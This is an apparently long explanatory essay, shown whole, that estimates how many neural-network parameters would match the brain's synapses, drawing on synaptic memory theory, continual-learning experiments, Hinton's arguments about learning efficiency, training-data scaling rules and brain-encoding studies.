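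Real synapses behave somewhat like the chain. They become harder to weaken after a long series of strengthening events, and memories last longer when repetitions are suitably spaced. Benna and Fusi's model reproduces both effects, though other models might too. As a sharper test, they propose strengthening and weakening a synapse at random at least a thousand times and measuring how slowly its strength loses all trace of its earlier values. Their model's memory gets drastically worse when strengthening and weakening are not well balanced. The model also gives the synapse's visible strength 20 to 50 levels, whereas Dorkenwald and colleagues found two sizes of synapse in mouse cortex. Two sizes fit the cascade model better, which would put cortical memory nearer the square-root law.

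### How many of the synapses count

N in these formulas is the number of *independent* synapses, which may be much smaller than the number in the brain. In the Hopfield model, a classic memory network, every neuron connects to every other, so n neurons have about n² synapses, but the network can recall only about 0.14 × n random memories. Its neurons all receive nearly the same inputs, so their synapses store overlapping information. Fusi counts only the synapses on a single neuron as independent. For a cortical neuron with 10,000 synapses, the formulas give about 23 memories for two-state synapses with q = 0.1, 37 for slow ones and 1,100 for hidden-variable chains.

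But different memories can use different neurons. If 5% of the neurons are active in each memory, and a synapse changes only when the neurons at both its ends are active, each memory changes 0.25% of the synapses and lasts about 400 times longer. If memories use even fewer neurons, their lifetime can grow almost with the square of the number of neurons, which in a fully connected network means almost in proportion to the number of synapses, even if each synapse has only two states. But each memory then holds less information, and Fusi doubts that activity across large circuits is sparse enough to solve the problem on its own.

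Real memories also aren't random. Someone who already knows what a kitchen looks like needs to store only what was unusual about the one they visited yesterday. The theory applies to what is left after the brain has used such similarities, which may be a small part of each experience. One memory's worth of unpredictable detail a minute, over a lifetime, is probably too high an estimate for some kinds of memory and too low for others, such as vision.

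### A fast learner and a slow one

A brain can also divide the work between two regions. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the hippocampus learns new events quickly and the cortex learns slowly. The hippocampus *replays* the new events, mixed with older ones, so that the cortex can find weights that suit both. The rounds of A and B did the same for the unit with two weights. In the digit example, a network that saves some 0s and 1s and mixes them with later digits forgets much less.

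Several findings support the division. Hippocampal synapses can change after a single event, as the experiments on dendritic plateaus showed. Damage to the hippocampus can stop a person from forming new memories of facts and events while leaving old ones intact, so the old ones must be stored at least partly elsewhere. During sleep, hippocampal neurons replay activity patterns from recent experience in brief bursts called sharp-wave ripples, which are coordinated with slow waves and spindles in the cortex. According to Behrouz and colleagues, this replay strengthens memories and helps move them to the cortex, and poor sleep can impair the process.

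These findings are good evidence that replay helps store new memories, but weaker evidence that it protects old cortical knowledge, which the comparison with networks depends on. The best support for this protective effect comes from artificial networks, where interleaving old examples with new ones clearly reduces forgetting.

A fast store needs relatively few synapses. With q = 0.01, 10^12 two-state synapses keep a memory readable while about 920 more memories are stored, or for roughly a waking day at one a minute. This lifetime grows only logarithmically with the number of synapses, so a store with a ten-thousandth as many keeps a memory readable for half as long. The slow store needs more synapses, and replay doesn't remove its limit. For random memories, replaying each one ten times has the same effect as making the slow synapses ten times easier to change, which shortens every memory's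 life. Replay saves capacity if the brain selects what to repeat. If it replays one memory in ten, memories in the slow store last about ten times longer.

### Networks that change their weights while in use

Researchers have started to build language models that keep learning after training. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes one that trains on the text it reads. It predicts each next token and, after every 1,000 tokens, updates some of its weights by gradient descent. The original training prepares the weights for these updates by minimising the prediction error that remains after them.

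In a model with 760 million parameters, about 88 million, all in the last six of its 24 layers, keep changing after training. Each of these six layers also has a part that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in training. The researchers made room for this part by shrinking others, so the total number of parameters stayed the same. Their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, predicted texts of up to 128,000 tokens slightly better than an ordinary Transformer that could look back at every token.

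This is direct evidence that continual learning need not take more parameters, but the test was short. A text of 128,000 tokens is about one long book, and the weight changes last for one document. When only one or three layers could learn, the model fell behind as texts got longer, while 12 layers did no better than six. At the longest texts, six layers provided nearly 700 changeable weights per token, and three provided about half as many, which was too few. If the need grew in proportion to the text, 10 million tokens would take about 7 billion changeable weights. Nobody has tested whether it does, and compression might well improve with more text.

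The model also lost exact details. When Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in 128,000 tokens of text, it found the key 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the ordinary Transformer. People also forget most of the exact wording of a book, so this forgetting is arguably closer to how a brain learns. But it means that two models with the same prediction error may not remember equally well.

Behrouz and colleagues give different blocks of weights different learning speeds. Fast blocks adapt to recent text and soon forget it, while slow blocks rarely change. Knowledge that a fast block loses can return from a slower one, much as the later beakers restore the first. They tested this by having a model learn two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from text in its context. An ordinary model translated either language reasonably well when it learned only that one, but much worse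 when it learned both in sequence. A version with three extra levels of memory almost recovered the original quality.

The method puts a trained model's existing weights into these levels, so it doesn't obviously need a larger network. But two languages are far fewer than the thousands of things a person learns in sequence. If a model's weights change as it learns from each user, every user also needs a separate copy of them, whereas a company can serve everyone from one frozen copy. The separate copies take more storage but don't increase the number of parameters that a single model needs.

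### Memory outside the weights

Most deployed systems avoid the problem by keeping their weights fixed and saving notes, procedures or past conversations to files, which adds no parameters. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from preventing forgetting inside one model to deciding where in a whole system to store new abilities.

It works only partly so far. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much AI systems improve with experience. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have obscure names, and it scores better if it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system learned becomes wrong. To separate learning from general ability, the researchers also ran each system without any memory of earlier questions and calculated

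gain = (score with memory − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in view, gained 25.4%, while the same model with a notepad that it edited itself gained 18.2%. Systems often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested newer models on 120 professional tasks, each a series of five assignments that build on one another. The weights stayed frozen, but the systems could keep notes and skills from one task to the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt. These scores reflect general skill as well as learning, so they are weaker evidence about memory than the gains that Asawa and colleagues measured.

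External notes can also suffer from a kind of forgetting. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, describes an experiment in which a model repeatedly condensed its written memories. The notes helped at first, but eventually the system did worse than with no memory. *Learning on the Job* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that systems with frozen weights can learn from the feedback they get in ordinary work. Better notes may therefore close much of the gap without changing the size of networks.

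### Is the brain's count a better guide for a network that never stops learning?

Some of the brain's synapses probably exist to store a lifetime of memories without overwriting them. A network with frozen weights doesn't need that capacity, and a network with external notes needs much less of it. The brain's need to learn continually therefore lowers k for both kinds of network.

The theory allows a very rough estimate of how much capacity continual learning loses. In shuffled training with precise weights, a unit with 10,000 weights can learn up to about 20,000 random patterns. By the formulas for continual learning, 10,000 synapses keep about 1,100 memories if they have hidden variables and 37 if they are slow two-state synapses. Shuffled training therefore stores about 18 times as many in the first case and 540 times as many in the second. The comparison is loose, since the figure for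 shuffled training counts correct answers and the figures for continual learning count traces that an ideal observer could still detect. It also applies only to random facts stored without sparse activity, whereas much of what people learn consists of skills and patterns that new experience reinforces.

Brains also seem to have spare capacity. Behrouz and colleagues mention children who had one brain hemisphere removed or disabled, usually to treat severe epilepsy, and went on to live largely normal lives. Halving the synapses would halve memory under the proportional law and cut it by about 30% under the square-root law. But a normal life may not use the full capacity, and the remaining hemisphere may have formed extra connections, so these cases can't show which law is right.

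A factor between 0.1 and 1 seems reasonable for a frozen network, and about a half is a fair guess. A half would lower the running estimate of k from about a seventh to about a fourteenth, making 100 trillion synapses equivalent to roughly 7 trillion parameters.

If a network had to keep a lifetime of knowledge in its own weights, the factor would be closer to 1, and k would stay at about a seventh. The brain's synapse count would then be a somewhat better guide to the network's size, because both systems would be doing the same job. It would still be a poor guide if the network used simple weights without the hidden variables that synapses have. Under the square-root law, such a network would need 100 times as many weights to remember ten times as much, and could need more parameters than the brain has synapses.

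## Who gets more out of each connection, and who needs less experience?

The differences so far put k at about a fourteenth for a network that stops learning after training. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped introduce backpropagation, has made an argument that would put k far lower. He compares what chatbots know with how few connections they have, so his argument doesn't depend on estimates of noise, spikes or memory.

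### Hinton's argument

Hinton went public with the idea in spring 2023, soon after he resigned from Google. *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter than humans* (Hamilton, 2023) reports his estimate that ChatGPT had 500 billion to a trillion connections, against 100 trillion in the brain. He said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, knew "hundreds of times more" than any single human, and suggested that it might have a much better learning algorithm. Later that year he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that a chatbot knows far more with its trillion connections than a person does with a hundred trillion, and that this suggests "it's got a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections" (quoted by Digital Scholarship).

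The argument has four steps:

1. A large chatbot has about a hundredth as many connections as a brain.
2. It knows hundreds or thousands of times more than any person.
3. Each of its connections therefore holds far more knowledge than a synapse does.
4. The likely reason is that backpropagation packs knowledge into connections better than the brain's learning rule.

The latest version of the argument follows the same steps with newer numbers. In a January 2026 lecture in Hobart, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), Hinton said that GPT-5 has about 1% as many connections as a brain but holds thousands of times more knowledge. If "thousands" means one thousand, each of its connections holds 100,000 times as much as a synapse, and k is 0.00001. A network with a billion parameters would then match a human brain. Networks of that size exist and are far less capable than a person,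 so either one of the steps is wrong or knowledge is a poor measure of what a brain's connections do.

Hinton used to describe the same contrast without ranking the two. He told *Wired* in 2018 that deep learning does well with few connections if it has many examples, while the brain uses lots of connections to extract knowledge quickly (quoted in ArtsJournal's *Should AI Learn How To Think More Like Human Brains?*, 2018). In *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), he said that neural networks cope surprisingly well with little data and many parameters, "but people are even better". At an October 2023 panel held by CBMM, an MIT centre that studies brains and machines, he said he had believed for 50 years that making AI more like the brain would make it work better, but no longer did.

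### How many connections does a chatbot have?

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4 or GPT-5, so the figure of 1% is a guess. Unofficial estimates put a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, at around 10 trillion parameters, which would be about 10% of the brain's synapse count. The percentage also depends on whether one counts all of a model's weights or only those in use. DeepSeek-V3, an open mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. The total is the fairer number to compare with synapses, because few of the brain's neurons are active at a time either.

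The gap could be as large as 300 to one if the brain has 300 trillion synapses, or as small as ten to one if the largest chatbots have 10 trillion parameters. Neither correction matters much to an argument that arrives at a factor of 100,000, and most of the uncertainty is in the argument's other steps.

### How much can a person know?

Chatbots almost certainly know hundreds of times more facts than any person, but a person hasn't had the chance to learn most of them. A child hears very roughly 100 million words by the age of 13. At that rate, an 80-year-old has heard about 600 million. Someone who also reads a 100,000-word book every week for 70 years adds about 360 million more. In a second lecture, at Queen's University in Canada, Hinton put the information in a word at about 6 bits, according to Stellar Moments. All the words this person hears and reads therefore come to about 6 billion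 bits, or three quarters of a gigabyte, and people forget most of what they read.

A network's capacity is much larger. As the section on noise explained, a single unit can learn about two random yes-or-no answers per adjustable weight, or two bits per weight. A Transformer has many units and its knowledge isn't random, so this is only a rough guide. At that rate, a trillion parameters could hold about 2 trillion bits, more than 300 times everything the well-read person ever heard or read.

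So steps 1 and 2 can both be true without backpropagation being any better than the brain's learning rule. The network both trains on and can store far more information than a person takes in through language. Large open models are now trained on 15 trillion to 40 trillion tokens. At about 4 bits per token, that is 60 trillion to 160 trillion bits, so a trillion parameters could store only 1% to 3% of it word for word. The network has too few connections to memorize its training text and has to find patterns that let it predict many facts at once, while a person is limited by how few facts they encounter.

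The same calculation shows that the comparison covers very little of the brain. At one bit per synapse, the lowest of the estimates given earlier, 100 trillion synapses can store 100 trillion bits. Everything the well-read person heard or read would fill less than 0.01% of that. The other synapses are used to recognise faces, plan movements and remember what a room looked like, or they make up for noise, or they are spare. Counting facts per connection leaves all of that out.

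To test step 4 properly, researchers would have to give a brain and a network the same experience and then shrink both until they began to forget, which nobody can do with people. The nearest substitute is to train artificial networks of the same size with different learning rules. Those experiments suggested that the learning rule lowers k to between 0.1 and 1. That supports Hinton's view that backpropagation may be better than what synapses do, but it does not support a factor anywhere near 100,000.

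### Mortal computation

Hinton's second explanation for how much chatbots know is more convincing. Digital computers keep software and hardware separate, so thousands of machines can run identical copies of a network. In the abstract for a talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he contrasts this with low-power analog hardware, which would use the quirks of its own parts, as a brain does. The weights it learned would be useless on any other machine and lost when the hardware died. He calls this *mortal computation*.

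Copies of a digital network can pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Suppose a weight is 0.5 in two copies that read different texts. Learning from its own text would raise the weight by 0.02 in one copy and lower it by 0.01 in the other. The average change is a rise of 0.005, so both copies set the weight to 0.505. If the copies average after every step, the result is the same as if one network had read both texts in a single step. With 10,000 copies, each benefits from 10,000 times as much text as it read itself.

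Averaging the weights of two networks fails when they have learned separately. In a chain of three neurons, weights of 0.5 and 3 multiply the input by 1.5, and so do weights of −1 and −1.5. Averaging the two pairs gives −0.25 and 0.75, which multiply the input by about −0.19, so the average loses what both chains had learned. Averaging would work even less well for brains, because no synapse in one brain corresponds to a particular synapse in another.

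People have to pass on knowledge through behaviour and language instead. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits, while two digital copies can share something like a billion bits at a time, ten million times as much. Even networks of different designs can share knowledge faster than people can by speaking. In *distillation*, a small network learns to copy the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next token, perhaps 32,000 numbers at each step. In Hinton's example, the larger network sees a picture of a BMW and gives a higher probability to "garbage truck" than to "carrot". Both are wrong, but the difference teaches the smaller network something about what cars are like.

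The Korean article *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (OhmyNews) argues that it misleads the public to say that copies of an AI system learn and share instantly. The copies that talk to users have frozen weights, so they don't learn from one another as they work. Two machines running the same network may also give slightly different results, because they round numbers and schedule their work differently. Data from different places may call for opposite changes to the same weight.

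The objection is right about most deployed chatbots. However, companies train large networks by pooling the weight changes from many copies, which is why one network can read in months what would take a person millions of years. Opposite changes from different copies are not a special problem, because a single network that read both texts would face the same conflict. Tiny rounding differences do no harm if the copies start each step with the same weights.

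In the abstract for his 2025 Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture at the University of Bristol, Hinton gave sharing as one reason that chatbots know thousands of times more than any person. Sharing between copies of a network increases how much it reads, but gives it no more weights to store what it learns. If sharing explains why chatbots know so much, their knowledge per connection is weaker evidence that they have a better learning rule.

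### A hundred thousand synapses for every second

Hinton described the brain's side of this imbalance years earlier in his slides *How to do backpropagation in a brain*. He wrote that synapses are much easier to come by than training cases, since people have 10^14 synapses and live for about 10^9 seconds. That is 100,000 synapses per second of life. A billion seconds is only about 32 years, so the figure for an 80-year life is the 40,000 given earlier.

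In an interview for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), Hinton used eye movements to estimate how many training examples the brain gets. A person's gaze settles on something perhaps 10 billion times in a lifetime, and if each of these fixations is one training example, the brain has 10,000 synapses per example. Statisticians traditionally expected a model with so many parameters per example to overfit. Hinton tried the same ratio on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, using a network of about half a billion parameters and ordinary backpropagation plus "a few tricks", and it worked. He thinks this is because such a large network soon makes no mistakes on its training pictures, so it has nothing more to learn from them and stops changing. Handwritten digits are easy, but the test shows that backpropagation can work with far more connections than examples.

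Language models are at the other extreme. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a network's size and its training text. Their answer, known as the Chinchilla rule after the model they trained, was about 20 tokens per parameter. Companies now often train small models on much more text than the rule recommends, because small models cost less to run for millions of users. The table compares some open models with a child's experience of language.

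| Learner | Connections | Words or tokens | Tokens per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule | any number | 20 times as many | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 37 |
| Llama 3.1, smallest version | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Child aged 13 | 100 trillion | 100 million | 0.000001 |

A network with 100 trillion parameters would need 2,000 trillion training tokens under the Chinchilla rule, which is 50 times the size of the largest training sets reported for open models. Companies would be unlikely to build a brain-sized network even if they could afford one, because they don't have enough text to train it.

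The last row of the table counts only words, but children also see. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of image networks, estimated in 2024 that a child's optic nerves deliver more than a petabyte of data in the first four years of life, while a model trained on 10 trillion tokens receives about 20 terabytes. He assumed that each nerve fibre carries 80 bits per second. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second, or about 10 per fibre. At that rate, allowing for the overlap between the two eyes, a 12-year-old has received about 2,400 trillion bits through the eyes, which is still about 15 times the information in a 40-trillion-token training set.

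Measured this way, the brain gets plenty of data. It has received 24 bits per synapse by the age of 12, while the Chinchilla rule gives a network about 80 bits per parameter. But this count probably overstates how much vision contributes, because most of what reaches the eye barely changes from one second to the next. People who are born blind also grow up about as intelligent as everyone else, so visual input can't be the main reason human learning works. The useful amount of experience per synapse lies somewhere between the millionth of a word in the table and these 24 bits, but nobody knows where.

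### What spare connections can buy

If a brain is short of experience, it could perhaps make up for that with size. Larger networks do need less data to reach a given loss, and some writers on AI explain children's fast learning partly in this way. The formula behind the Chinchilla rule suggests a limit to how far this can go:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows.

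Suppose that the second and third terms are equal, as they roughly are for a network that follows the rule, and that α and β are both a third. Adding parameters without limit removes the second term, so the network can do equally well if the third term doubles. This happens when the data falls to an eighth, so unlimited connections would replace at most seven eighths of the data. But a child hears 150,000 to 400,000 times fewer words than a large model reads. If the formula holds that far from the sizes it was fitted to, which nobody has tested, size explains very little of the difference.

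The formula describes networks trained by gradient descent that mostly read each text once, and a brain with plenty of synapses might do better with another method. Gradient descent changes every weight a little for each example, because a large change would damage what the network learned from other examples. A learner with enough connections can instead change a small fraction of its synapses a lot after one event and use different synapses for the next. It then learns quickly with little interference, but each event uses up many connections. This method would suit an animal with 40,000 synapses for every second of its life, but not a company with trillions of tokens and a limited number of chips. The single-event learning in the hippocampus looks like this kind of rule.

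Such a rule stores events quickly but doesn't by itself find what they have in common. Hinton suggests in his slides that strong noise would help with that, because it guards against overfitting, and that random spikes could supply the noise. But he combines this noise with a form of backpropagation, and his test with handwritten digits used ordinary backpropagation. The brain's shortage of data is therefore a reason it might use a different learning rule, but not evidence that it does.

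A learner can also get more from the same experience by spending longer on it. Training a language model on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training it once on up to four times as much text. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to the ones in its training set, then trained language models on both the original and the new documents. On question-answering tests, this gave up to about 60% of the improvement from 20 times as much real text.

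The gains are larger in games. EfficientZero V2, a program that Wang and colleagues described in 2024, learns a model of how a game works, uses it to plan, and reanalyzes old games as the model improves. After about two hours of play, it beat the human baseline in 15 of 26 Atari games. It did very badly in others, scoring 100 points in *Private Eye*, where the human score is about 70,000. Animals may do something similar when they replay events during rest and sleep. All these methods use more computation per experience, which makes sense for a brain that is short of experience.

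### Are people more efficient learners?

The most striking comparisons are between people and networks that start from random weights. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first studied 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play. It then played against itself for about 13,300 years of game time, estimated from the speed and length of its training. A person can get good at the game in less than a year. But that person has already spent decades learning to see, plan and use a mouse, while AlphaStar had to learn everything from games of StarCraft.

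Dubey and colleagues (2018) showed how much people rely on what they already know. They removed the cues that players normally use from a simple platform game, for instance by making ladders hard to recognise and objects look alike. When they hid the main cues about objects together, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under two, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves. A learning program tested on a similar game was hardly affected by most of these changes, because it had never used the cues. The players were adults, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this knowledge people are born with and how much they learn in childhood.

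Evolution is the usual explanation for the rest. On this view, hundreds of millions of years of natural selection are the brain's equivalent of pretraining, and a lifetime is only the last stage. The size of the genome limits how literally we can take this comparison. The human genome has about 3 billion letters with four possible values each, or 6 billion bits. Even if all of it described the brain, it would provide only one bit for every 17,000 synapses. By contrast, copying a network with a trillion 16-bit weights transfers 16 trillion bits.

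Genes therefore can't hold anything like a set of trained weights. They can specify which regions connect to which, how synapses change, and what an animal finds rewarding or painful. This is more like designing a network and choosing its training method than like pretraining. Such inherited features might still matter a great deal. A curiosity drive, for example, takes few bits to describe, and rewards for novelty have helped programs play games in which points are rare. But an explanation of human learning that depends on detailed inherited knowledge has to fit that knowledge into a small part of the genome's 750 megabytes.

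Language allows a more direct test. The BabyLM Challenge asks researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly as many as a child hears. Warstadt and colleagues reported that the winning entries in the first round did better on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Presenting the text in a child-like order, from easy to hard, mostly didn't help. The tests were mainly about grammar and understanding sentences, and the rules let a model read the same words many times. So gradient descent can learn much of a language's grammar from about as many words as a child hears, which removes one popular example of humans learning from less experience. Neither gradient descent nor a child can learn the facts in trillions of words from 100 million.

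A trained model can also learn new things quickly without changing its weights, by using examples in the text it is given (*in-context learning*). At the CBMM panel, Hinton argued that this undermines the old claim that brains make better use of data. He said people used to compare an MIT undergraduate with a network that knew nothing, and that the difference is much smaller if you compare the undergraduate with a large language model on a new task. Both learn fast because they already know a lot. He cited no measurements, but a model that can follow the documentation of unfamiliar software after one reading is learning from very little.

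The comparison is fair for a task that takes an afternoon but less fair for one that takes a year, because what a model learns in context is lost once the text is gone, and continual learning remains harder for networks than for people. Pretraining should also be counted. A large model has read about 150,000 tokens or more for every word a child has heard by the age of 13, though the child's eyes may have taken in about 15 times as many bits as the model's text contains. So people clearly learn language from fewer words but may use more raw input. The gap in words is much smaller if the model only has to learn grammar.

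### Fewer connections in exchange for more data

The brain's shortage of experience probably lowers k, because a network with plenty of data needs fewer connections. In the Chinchilla formula, if the two terms again start out equal, unlimited data would let a network reach the same loss with an eighth of its parameters. If the brain has connections to spare, an even smaller network might be able to replace it. But if visual experience counts as a lot of data, the brain is not so short of data, and the factor is close to 1.

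A factor of 0.1 to 1 seems reasonable, with about a third as a guess. It partly overlaps with the effects of noise and continual learning, since spare synapses may exist for several reasons at once. Ignoring that overlap, a third would lower the running estimate from a fourteenth to about a fortieth, which makes 100 trillion synapses equivalent to 2 or 3 trillion parameters. To manage with so few connections, the network would need far more text than anyone could hear or read in a lifetime.

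## Do brains and trained networks arrive at similar solutions?

The differences covered so far would matter less if brains and networks ended up computing the same things. If a visual cortex and an image network picked out the same features in the same order, they would at least be doing the same job, so comparing their sizes would make more sense. An argument about evolution gives some reason to expect such similarity, and researchers have spent years testing for it with brain recordings.

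### Would evolution have found gradients?

Lillicrap and colleagues, who suggested that feedback shifts neurons' activity and that synapses learn from the shift, think evolution would have pushed brains towards approximate gradients. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Skilled behaviour depends on synapses many connections away from the muscles, so an animal that learns well has to assign credit to them.
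2. Trial and error with one shared reward signal gets slower as the number of neurons grows.
3. A more accurate error signal teaches an animal more from the same experience, and the cortex has plenty of feedback connections that could carry one.
4. Animals that learn faster tend to leave more offspring, so natural selection should favour circuits that come closer to the gradient.

Geometry supports a weak version of this. A small change in the weights lowers the loss only if its direction is less than 90° from the direction of steepest descent, which gradient descent follows. For small steps of a given length, the improvement is proportional to the cosine of that angle, so a step 25° off achieves 91% of the maximum improvement and one 80° off achieves 17%. Any rule that reliably improves performance in small steps therefore follows the gradient to some extent, but the phrase "approximate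 gradient" covers both very good and very bad rules.

The main objection to the idea that brains learn by following a gradient is that a gradient is the slope of some quantity, and a brain may not have a single quantity to improve. Evolution selects for surviving offspring, which no synapse can measure. The cerebellum seems to reduce errors in movement, while the hippocampus stores events after one exposure. Brains also have to save energy, fit inside a skull and learn from few examples, so a crude rule that works after one attempt may serve an animal better than an accurate one that needs thousands. Some abilities hardly depend on learning, such as a foal's ability to walk within hours of birth.

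The evolutionary argument is convincing against the crudest learning rules, at least for the cortex, where trial and error would be far too slow. It gives much weaker support for the idea that the brain's error signals are accurate, or that the brain and an engineer's network reduce the same errors. Supporters often point out that networks trained with backpropagation develop activity resembling the cortex's, but a different learning rule might produce similar activity from the same pictures.

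### How researchers measure the resemblance

Nobody can line up a network's weights with a brain's synapses, so researchers compare activity instead. The usual method has five steps:

1. Show a person or an animal a set of pictures, or play them stories, and record the brain's responses.
2. Run the same pictures or stories through the network and record the activity of the units in one layer.
3. Use most of the items to find, for each recording site, the weighted sum of unit activities that best predicts its responses.
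4. Predict the responses to the remaining items, and calculate the correlation between prediction and recording (1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship).
5. Repeat this for other layers and keep the best one.

Even a perfect model of the brain would not reach a correlation of 1, because the recordings are noisy. Researchers therefore estimate a *noise ceiling* by repeating the same item several times. One common formula is

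highest possible correlation = 1 / √(1 + noise / (n × signal))

where n is the number of repeats, and signal and noise are the amounts of variation that do and do not depend on the item. If the noise is four times the signal, the ceiling is 0.45 for a single presentation and 0.85 for the average of ten. A network whose predictions correlate at 0.5 with that average has reached about 59% of what is possible.

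Many studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. In the language study described next, each measurement covers a cube of brain 2.6 millimetres wide and is repeated every two seconds. At the density of the human cortex fragment that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped, that cube holds about 280,000 neurons and 2.6 billion synapses. A network can match the average activity of all those cells without working the way they do.

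### Language models and brain scans

Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, predicted brain scans of three people who had each listened to 20 hours of podcasts. They used language models of the same family with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. Prediction improved by about 4.4% for each tenfold increase in parameters, and the 30-billion-parameter model did about 15% better than the smallest. Larger models brought no further improvement.

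The amount of brain data mattered far more. Using ten times as many stories improved the predictions by 122%. A shortage of brain data probably also explains why the gains stopped at 30 billion parameters. The regression used each unit's activity at four time delays, so it had 28,672 inputs with the 30-billion-parameter model and 36,864 with the 66-billion-parameter model. There were only about 33,000 measurements, so with the larger model the regression had more weights to fit than data points.

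This raises the worry that larger networks do better only because they give the regression more variables. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) tested this by also making predictions from untrained networks with random weights. On most of its reading-time and brain-scan datasets, the untrained networks also improved with size. The advantage of trained networks over untrained ones shrank as the networks grew, and on most datasets it reached zero at a few billion parameters. According to the same paper, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) found that a sentence's length and position explained most of what one untrained network could predict.

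Some of the resemblance survives stricter tests. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that it remained after he reduced the number of dimensions, and that it appeared only in models trained on human language. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) reports that predictions of brain activity were usually best with a small part of a model's activity, often better than with all of it. So the resemblance between brains and language models seems real, but most of a large model's activity adds little to it.

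Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, measured how closely language models resemble the brain by using them to predict brain scans of nine people listening to stories. Models with 3 billion parameters did as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while those with 1 to 1.5 billion did clearly worse. Most methods of storing the weights at lower precision barely changed the predictions, even when they made the model worse at grammar. However, each model received at most 20 earlier words, which may have hidden an advantage of larger models in following a long story.

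The models' resemblance to language areas therefore probably stops improving at a few billion parameters, as far as fMRI can detect. But the 14-billion-parameter models can do things that the 3-billion-parameter models can't, and the scans don't detect the difference, so this plateau doesn't show that a few billion parameters can do everything those areas do.

### Vision models level off while their behaviour improves

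In vision, researchers can compare networks with recordings from electrodes in monkeys' brains, which are much more detailed than fMRI. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 image networks of different sizes and designs on different numbers of pictures. They scored each network on how well it predicted activity in four visual areas. They also scored its behaviour, meaning whether it confused the same objects that primates confuse. Both scores are fractions of the best possible. The fitted curves are

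match to neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

match to behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

where C is the training compute in units of 10^13 FLOP. The table shows what the curves give at four sizes. The last two rows are extrapolations.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Match to neurons | Match to behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10^19 (about what ResNet-152 took) | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10^22 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
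| 10^25 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The match to neurons levels off at less than half of the maximum, while the match to behaviour keeps rising very slowly. To reach 0.9 on behaviour, a network would need about 10^32 FLOP, ten trillion times as much as ResNet-152. The formula has the curve eventually reach 1 by construction, and no one could test whether it does.

One possible cause of the levelling off is that the networks solve the task differently from a monkey. Gokce and Schrimpf's results suggest this, since the better networks behave more like primates without becoming more like them internally. But the regressions for two of the four areas had only about 280 pictures of textures to learn from, and with so little data even a perfect model might score below 1.

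Training on more pictures improved networks' resemblance to the cortex more than adding parameters did. The best way to use ten times the compute was to train on about five times as many pictures with only twice as many parameters. Convolutional networks with random weights already resembled the cortex fairly well, so part of the resemblance comes from the design and not from learning.

Later studies mostly also find that size alone does little to make networks more like brains. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained one type of network from scratch at several sizes and compared it with fMRI scans in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. Going from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised the average correlation only from 0.096 to 0.107. These figures are not corrected for noise and average over many places in the brain that hardly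 respond to pictures, so the small increase is more informative than the low correlations themselves. The gains were mostly in higher areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, where an earlier plateau would have been easy to miss.

*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) compared networks with scalp recordings and found that larger networks did not match the brain better. In one pair, the larger network matched it less well. By contrast, *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that vision models with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to resemble the brain more, with a correlation of 0.53, and that the resemblance keeps growing as accuracy approaches its limit. Because that study compares different families of models, it separates the effect of size from the effects of design and training data less well than experiments that train each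 network from scratch.

### Many different networks get the same score

Very different networks can predict brain activity about equally well, so a good prediction score is limited evidence about how the brain works. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI scans of ten people watching three-second videos. For most visual areas, several models with different designs, goals and training data were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. The best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

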